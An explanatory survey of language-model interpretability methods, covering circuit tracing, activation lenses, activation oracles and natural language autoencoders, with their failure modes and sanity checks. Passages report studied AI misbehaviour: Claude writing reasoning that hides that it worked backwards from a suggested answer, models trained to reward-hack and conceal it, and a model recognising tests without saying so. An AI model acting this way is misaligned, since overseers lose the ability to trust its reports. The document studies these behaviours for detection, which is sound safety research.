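A single attention head or feed-forward block may do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made from them can be too coarse to explain much. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build circuits from features instead. The main obstacle is the nonlinear function inside each feed-forward block, which makes a neuron's response to one earlier feature depend on the rest of its input. As a result, there is no simple way to calculate how much each feature contributed. Their method works around this problem in five steps.

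The first step is to train transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder takes a feed-forward block's input and predicts its output, using a small number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

a₂ = JumpReLU(E₂h₂)

ŷ₂ = D₁₂a₁ + D₂₂a₂

In this example for layer 2, h₂ is the residual stream, E₂ holds the directions the features read from, and a₂ holds the features' strengths. The prediction ŷ₂ combines what the features of layers 1 and 2 write to layer 2. Training penalises prediction errors and the use of many features. A concept that persists through seven layers can appear as a chain of seven near-identical features in ordinary transcoders, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one feature.

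The second step replaces the feed-forward blocks with the transcoders, giving a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding the easiest ones. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so to study one prompt, the researchers add an error term to each layer's output, equal to the difference between the original block's output and the transcoder's.

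In the third step, the researchers freeze attention by copying the attention shares from the original model's run on the prompt. They also copy the factors that rescale the residual stream. The replacement model now matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The fourth step is to calculate how much each feature influences the others. With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to every feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and writes the vector (0.5, 1) for each unit of strength. If a "Texas" feature reads the stream with weights (2, 1), the dot product is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the contribution is 4 × 2 = 8. If the only route between them is an attention head that gives "Dallas" a share of 0.25 and copies the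 vector unchanged, the contribution is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

The fifth step is to prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers convert the contributions to each feature into shares, ignoring their signs, and multiply the shares along every path to the output. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", then "Dallas" supplies 30% of that feature's input through "Texas". They then remove whatever has little total influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has about 90% fewer features and other nodes, and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers also group similar features by hand.

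### Testing the graph on the original model

The finished graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers have to test it on the original model. They usually suppress a group of features, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature.

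One layer after an intervention, the changes in the local replacement and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The case studies are also fairly easy tests to pass, because the researchers changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They also kept attention frozen, so the experiments couldn't reveal any effect that depended on a change in attention.

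### Dallas, rhymes and addition

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They found that, at least on this prompt, the model gets from Dallas to Austin both by way of Texas and by a direct association. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin", and "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin".

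When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, it output "Sacramento". The second result alone would show only that the state features can control the answer. Together with the selective effect of suppressing "Dallas", it is good evidence that the model normally uses the state features as an intermediate step.

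The researchers also looked at how Claude writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the ending and the words leading up to it, while doing so at other tokens had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, perhaps because Claude doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks the relevant features.

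Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, while the other uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if Claude had added final digits of 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding final digits of 6 and 6 would give 92. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the usual school method of carrying the 1.

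The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. It was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

In another case, the researchers asked Claude to do a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and told it that someone had already got a final answer of 4. The graph showed that Claude worked backwards from the 4, although its written reasoning appeared to compute the cosine. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude gave the cosine as 0.8 to make the final answer 4. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the written reasoning led to those as well. This check doesn't require access to the model's internals.

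### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. Even in these cases, the researchers think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Error terms are part of the problem, because they feed into the graph but have no explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's average reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. The problem can be much worse with unusual prompts. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody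 could trace why Claude refused.

A more basic limit is that the graphs include the information that attention moves, but not why the model moved it. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, and omits the step in which an induction head would match the two "Aunts". When Claude correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B and to a feature marking the correct option, but not to how the model determined that 1945 was correct. In the cosine example, the graph can't explain why Claude used the suggested answer.

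Including attention makes the graphs much larger, because an attention score depends on pairs of features, one from each of two tokens. Haiku's transcoder has 235 active features per token on average, so a single head comparing two tokens could involve up to about 55,000 pairs.

The graphs also omit inactive features, which sometimes matter. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why Claude made something up, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about real and invented people, but this method only works if the researcher already suspects what to compare.

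### A known mechanism and newer kinds of model

Researchers can test the method by applying it to a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes such a test on GPT-2 small. The model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. Michael Hanna and others had already found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, with the boundary set by the starting year.

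Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which reached 59% accuracy in predicting tokens. Some of the most influential features promoted larger numbers, but they were less tidy than the neurons. One strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another, unexpected feature promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active before the second half of phrases like "pros and cons".

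This is a partial replication. The method found relevant features without much of the manual work that the earlier study needed, but someone who had only these features might not have arrived at the known mechanism. Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt, and suggests that combining several prompts might have produced a cleaner result. Transcoders may also break a general mechanism into special cases.

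The method has become much easier to use since 2025. In *open source circuit tracing*, Anthropic released a free library for making the graphs that was written by two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training the transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that processes images and text, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) extends it to image classifiers and similar models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses it to study how a model produces the information that a probe detects.

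*DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in image generators and uses the resulting graphs to choose which features to change when correcting a model's preference for a particular colour. Changing these features worked better than changing features chosen because they were active together. But on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the three generators tested, the changes still destroyed a third of the objects in the pictures.

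Several of these extensions keep the original method's main limitation, which is that it freezes attention. They include the vision-language study, the probe study and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which also limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features to save memory.

### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph uses the attention shares from one prompt and includes only the features active on it, so a different wording can produce a different graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features that seemed to be shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

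Averaging many graphs would help, but researchers would first need to know which prompts to include. An alternative is to ignore individual prompts and calculate the connections between features directly from the transcoder's weights, as the dot product of what one feature writes and what another reads. These connections are the same for every input, but many of them are interference between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this by giving more weight to pairs that are often active at the same time:

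adjusted connection = connection × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

where aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the earlier and the later feature. This makes the connections easier to interpret, but it can hide inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, and their adjusted connection is zero.

The approach worked best for addition, where the researchers could run all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. Most of the connections between these features made sense, and they showed how the method used for 36 + 59 extends to other sums. The researchers had made numerous mistakes when they labelled the features from ordinary text. For example, they had taken the feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They found this error by running the full set of problems, but nobody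 can list all the possible inputs for a behaviour like refusing harmful requests.

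## Translating activations into words

An attribution graph is readable only after someone has described its features, and those descriptions can be wrong, as some were for the features involved in addition. Other methods translate activations into words more directly. The simplest needs no training, while the most elaborate trains two extra copies of the model.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

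The logit lens multiplies the stream at a middle layer by U, the matrix that normally produces the logits after the last layer. On the Dallas prompt, a researcher might see "Texas" among the highest-scoring tokens halfway through the network and "Austin" at the end.

This can work because the blocks only add to the stream, so a direction that means "Austin" in the last layer often means much the same a few layers earlier. But a network need not use the same directions in every layer. Suppose the stream has two entries, and U takes the score for "web" from the first and the score for "spider" from the second. A middle layer stores "spider" in the first entry, and later layers move it to the second. If the middle layer's stream is (2, 0.5), the logit lens gives "web" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0.5, when "spider" should have the higher score.

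The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a linear map that converts the stream before U reads it. Researchers train the map to make the result match the model's final output. In the example, it could learn to swap the two entries. But this training rewards predicting the answer, whatever the layer represents. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a well-trained tuned lens would show "8" as early as possible, even at a layer where the model had only worked out "spider". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this happened on prompts with unspoken steps, and that the tuned lens was less useful than the plain logit lens for following those steps.

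### The Jacobian lens

Their own method, the Jacobian lens, also puts a matrix in front of U, but they calculate the matrix from causes and effects inside the model. A Jacobian is a table of rates. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one entry of the final stream changes when one entry of the middle layer's stream changes slightly. The lens uses an average:

J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(middle stream at position t)

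The average covers 1,000 prompts and every pair of positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t. To read an activation h, the researchers compute Jh, rescale it as the model would, multiply by U, and list the highest-scoring tokens.

In the two-entry example, raising either entry in the middle layer raises the other entry at the end by the same amount. J therefore has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and it turns (2, 0.5) into (0.5, 2). Now "spider" scores 2 and "web" scores 0.5, as they should. If J left every vector unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

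Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate an activation's general meaning from its effect in any one prompt. In a question about legs, the "spider" direction might mostly raise the logit of "8", and in a question about bites it might raise that of "venom". These particular effects should fade in the average, leaving a general tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point.

Some of the lens's readings closely follow the steps of a calculation. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. In the lens, 21 reaches the top of the list first, 42 reaches it after about another 8% of the network's layers, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers.

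### Swapping an unspoken concept

A list of plausible words doesn't show that the model uses them, so the researchers tested some of them by intervention. On the question about legs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the lens's "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

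They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time choosing the replacement concept at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model still had to work out the number of legs after the concept swap. If the "ant" direction contained a little "6" and the swap simply inserted the answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

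The researchers also used the same swap on different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 kinds of question, including some about months, animals or numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They failed mostly when the original concept had been weak in the lens before the swap, and they worked worst for number words.

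Surprisingly, a small part of the activation had a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers built a separate direction for each unspoken concept from the average activations on prompts that implied it. They then split that direction into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its normal values. They compare the lens directions to a "global workspace", a theory from neuroscience in which a small amount of information is available to many of the brain's processes at once. The lens doesn't depend on that comparison, and the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

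### Words that are present but unused

The same researchers found that a word can appear in the lens without affecting the model's output. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and asked it either to name a famous author in the passage's language or to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens for both tasks. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's activations, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

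The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept some count of the characters. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked Claude for the count. A safety researcher who finds no trace of "deceive" in the lens therefore can't conclude very much, particularly about behaviour that came up often in the model's training.

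Even a suspicious word can be hard to interpret. The researchers studied a model that first trained on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs). On ordinary coding requests, the lens output for this model included words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which were almost absent for a comparison model. But these words already appeared after the training on documents, before any reinforcement learning, so they may reflect what the model had read about cheating as much as any disposition to cheat.

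The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how the listed words relate to one another, and in about the first third of the network the lists are mostly noise. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the method "a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens" and points out that it finds the variables in a computation but not the steps that produce them.

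The Jacobian lens may not always be an improvement. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the two lenses on small, older models. The Jacobian lens did worse on all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and on 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This doesn't invalidate the swaps, which changed Claude's answers, but the lens's advantage may depend on the model or on how researchers score it.

In October 2026 Anthropic described the J++ lens, a refinement by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, and some positions have very noisy gradients that distort the average. The new version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much to weight it. In practice, it mostly discards the noisy clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, and it revealed unspoken intermediate steps more reliably than the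 original.

### Labelling neurons and features automatically

Researchers who study individual neurons or features have far too many to describe by hand. The usual solution is to show a language model the texts on which a neuron is most active and have it write a label. To score the label, a second model reads only the label and some new text, then predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. The OpenAI project that Cammarata started made this approach popular in 2023 by using GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2.

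Suppose a feature responds to places in both Texas and Oklahoma, and the labelling model has called it "Texas":

| Token | True activation | Predicted from "Texas" | Predicted from "Texas and Oklahoma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| rain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Austin | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Tulsa | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The first label scores 0.58 and the second scores 1. (Correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't matter that the predictions go up to 10.) But if the test text hadn't included Tulsa, the "Texas" label would also have scored 1. A high score means little unless the test includes near misses, and Goodfire's easier test of its neuron labels didn't include any.

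These scores also cover only what activates a neuron. A separate test is needed to detect a label that misses the neuron's effect on the output, as happened with the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Training a model to answer questions

A label describes a neuron or feature in general. To find out what a model represents at a particular moment, a researcher can give the activation to a language model and ask about it. Unmodified models can answer such questions to some extent, but training improves their answers considerably.

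Training requires correct answers, though, and nobody knows the correct description of an activation. LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and others introduced in 2024, solves this by controlling the text the activation comes from. For example, the researchers instruct a model to talk like a pirate and save its activations during a conversation. They train a second model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone, and they know the correct answer because they wrote the instruction.

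Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks. They added yes-or-no questions about sentiment, truth and other properties, and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle gets activations from a stretch of text and predicts up to 20 of the tokens before or after it. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the second layer, software adds the activation v to the oracle's own stream h at that position:

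h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, this doubles v to (6, 8) before adding it to h. The added vector therefore always has the same length as h, whatever the size of the original activation. Training used about a million examples and took ten hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The researchers tested the oracles on information that was not in the text. In one test, they used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, they trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models correctly named details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for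 an untrained model. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35% of the time.

An oracle is wrong most of the time on these tests, but it recovers some information that it could not have read in the prompt. A method that used only prompts did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret the researchers tried.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the errors to the LatentQA training data. Many of its questions are about details of a long prompt that the activations may not contain, which teaches an oracle to guess. To replace this data, they had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. This and several other changes raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.435 on their benchmark, where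 chance performance is zero. They also trained oracles for some difficult, specific tasks, but these oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

### Natural language autoencoders

A researcher has to think of a possibility, such as the user being Russian, before asking an oracle about it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, produce descriptions of activations without needing a question, and their training doesn't require known answers.

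An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. With V for the verbaliser and R for the reconstructor, training minimises

average of |h − R(V(h))|²

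This is the reconstruction part of a sparse autoencoder's objective, except that text replaces the list of feature strengths. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which they calculate by dividing this error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the ratio from 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

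The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbaliser can't, because it samples each word randomly and gradients can't pass through that step. It is therefore trained with reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation. If three descriptions lead to reconstruction errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

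The objective doesn't require the text to make sense, and in early experiments some runs began producing garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers now first train both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation, and they add a penalty for drifting too far from normal language. Training on the summaries alone gives a fraction of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8.

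The two parts could still have developed a private code within normal-looking prose. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

As reconstruction improved, the descriptions also became more informative. The researchers tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they knew what an activation should contain, and scores in all five improved during training. Some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. A language model that could read the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that the tasks require one.

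### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it tested Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

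In another case, the model had to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were active before the model called the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model reported 491 instead of the tool's result. The researchers interpreted this as the model detecting the mismatch, not as a plan to deceive.

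Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs also suggested Opus 4.6 recognised tests much more often than its written reasoning showed. Signs of this awareness appeared in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, though the model never mentioned being tested. They also appeared on 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

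Nobody can check these figures against what the model represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed as expected. Steering the model towards a direction for "this is a test" raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

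The percentages can overstate or understate how often the model recognizes a test. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the NLA's description of any token mentioned a test. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test on 0.1% of tokens, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as showing awareness from errors alone. At 1% of tokens, the figure would be 39%. But in a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant sentence. The rates are still useful for comparing one test with another, which is how the researchers recommend using them.

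### Looking for a hidden goal

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. Anthropic had also trained the model to hide that it was doing this. An AI agent investigated the model without access to its training data. Anthropic reports that the agent identified the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

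This is an improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The layer also mattered. Explanations from an NLA just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. When the agent could search the documents the model had learned the idea from, plain text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

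The Jacobian lens gives a signal with less compute on a model trained in the same way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". It never showed them in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither word.

### Fluent guesses

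Verbalisers often make things up. Given a poem about a rabbit, the NLA for Opus 4.6 quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Reinforcement learning didn't noticeably reduce the frequency of such errors. Questions can make the problem worse by suggesting what to invent. When the researchers asked an oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it confidently explained why a brand name was memorable.

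It is easy to check a description's claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this on a large scale and found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. These findings may not apply to claims about the model's reasoning, which are what most people want from a verbaliser.

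A researcher can ask an oracle the same question many times and check whether the answers agree. When Bauer and colleagues tried this on the secret-word models, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Out of 1,000 cases, this would keep about 183 correct answers and discard about 283 cases that a single answer would have gotten right. Checking for agreement filters out random guesses, but not mistakes that the oracle makes every time. For instance, oracles built on Qwen tended to answer "No" regardless of the question. On one test this gave an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance, although the gap between their logits for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83.

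### Descriptions inferred from the text

A verbaliser's output can be correct without revealing anything a reader couldn't infer from the transcript. Activations contain a lot of information about the preceding words, so the verbaliser may reconstruct those words and infer its answer from them. Researchers call this text inversion. NLA descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the prompt.

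The basic check is to give the same question to a language model that sees only the text. Bauer and colleagues did this when asking why a model was about to go back over its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 using only the last activation and 2.10 using the last 50, which was above the text-only model. A stricter check asks about information that isn't in the text, such as the secret words and the invented people. Researchers can do this only with models they have trained for the purpose, so a good result doesn't guarantee that an oracle's answer about an ordinary conversation draws on anything beyond the text.

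### One opaque model explaining another

Even when the text can't account for a description, the verbaliser may have added content that isn't in the activation. It can do this much more easily than a linear probe because it is a full language model, and nobody can see which part of an activation led it to write a given sentence.

In the hidden-goal test, some of what the NLA's verbaliser wrote about reward models could have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. The NLA's training text didn't include the documents about reward models, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs seem to work on other fine-tuned versions of the same model, so researchers could repeat the test with a verbaliser copied from a version that wasn't trained on those documents.

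The best check so far is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. For a couplet that Opus 4.6 would normally end with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. In another test, the prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with random steering. This result is more convincing because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

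None of these checks would catch information that a verbaliser leaves out. For example, a model may represent a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a form that no verbaliser can put into words, even if a probe could detect it.

### Use in production

The compute NLAs require limits how widely companies can use them. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so it is impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer before U.

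Anthropic nevertheless considers this a promising direction. When Lindsey announced the team's change of priorities in December 2026, he wrote that translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

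## Checking that an explanation is true

Researchers can test an interpretability method by applying it to something that can't have the property they are looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study that did this. The neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations.

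The mistake was statistical. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the researchers tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 volumes and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in each, about ten would look active in a dead fish.

Méloux and colleagues argue that a network with random weights is interpretability's equivalent of the dead salmon. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through such a network, an untrained BERT model. Several principal components of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. This can happen because even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that reviews containing the vector for "awful" tend to be negative.

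### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used models from the open Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to each trained model and to three randomised versions of it. One had the weights from before training, one had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and one kept the trained token vectors but randomised everything else. As a control, they replaced each token's vector in the trained model with fresh noise, so the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

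Another language model then wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE and used them to judge which tokens in other examples activated each feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest model. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

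The features themselves were different, though. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model before training, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". A description like "the word *papers*" is correct and easy to apply, so it scores well, but it has nothing to do with what the model later learned. Heap and colleagues measured the difference using entropy, which is higher when a feature's activity is spread over more tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models entropy rose in the later layers, while in randomised models it tended to stay low. So SAEs find something extra in a trained model that the average description score doesn't show.

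### Forty-five thousand readings of one small network

A method can also fail by giving too many explanations of a network that did learn something. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to let them list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

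They tried every combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are 1". On average, 535.8 different sets of gates fitted a circuit's activations, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

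The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. A network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. In one network, for example, a neuron represents "both inputs are 1" under one explanation and "not both" under another, which is the same information with the label reversed. But other explanations place the same step in different neurons, and a researcher who found one of them would have no reason to look for the other. The only test the circuits had to pass was giving the right output. Some would probably fail a test that also required researchers to account for the parts they left out.

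### Matching any network to any algorithm

A more demanding test is causal abstraction, in which a researcher changes an intermediate step in both the network and a proposed algorithm and checks whether they respond in the same way. For example, given the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", a simple algorithm might first work out whether the first or second name is repeated, then output the other name.

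1. The researcher picks a second sentence, ending in "Juana gave it to", where the first name is repeated.
2. They run the algorithm on the original sentence but insert the intermediate value from the second. It now outputs "Kristi" instead of "Juana".
3. In the network, they patch the activations that they think hold this value from the second sentence into the original, and see whether it also outputs "Kristi".

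Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two outputs agree. Researchers usually find the right part of the activations by training a linear map, which amounts to looking for a set of directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map's complexity, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations.

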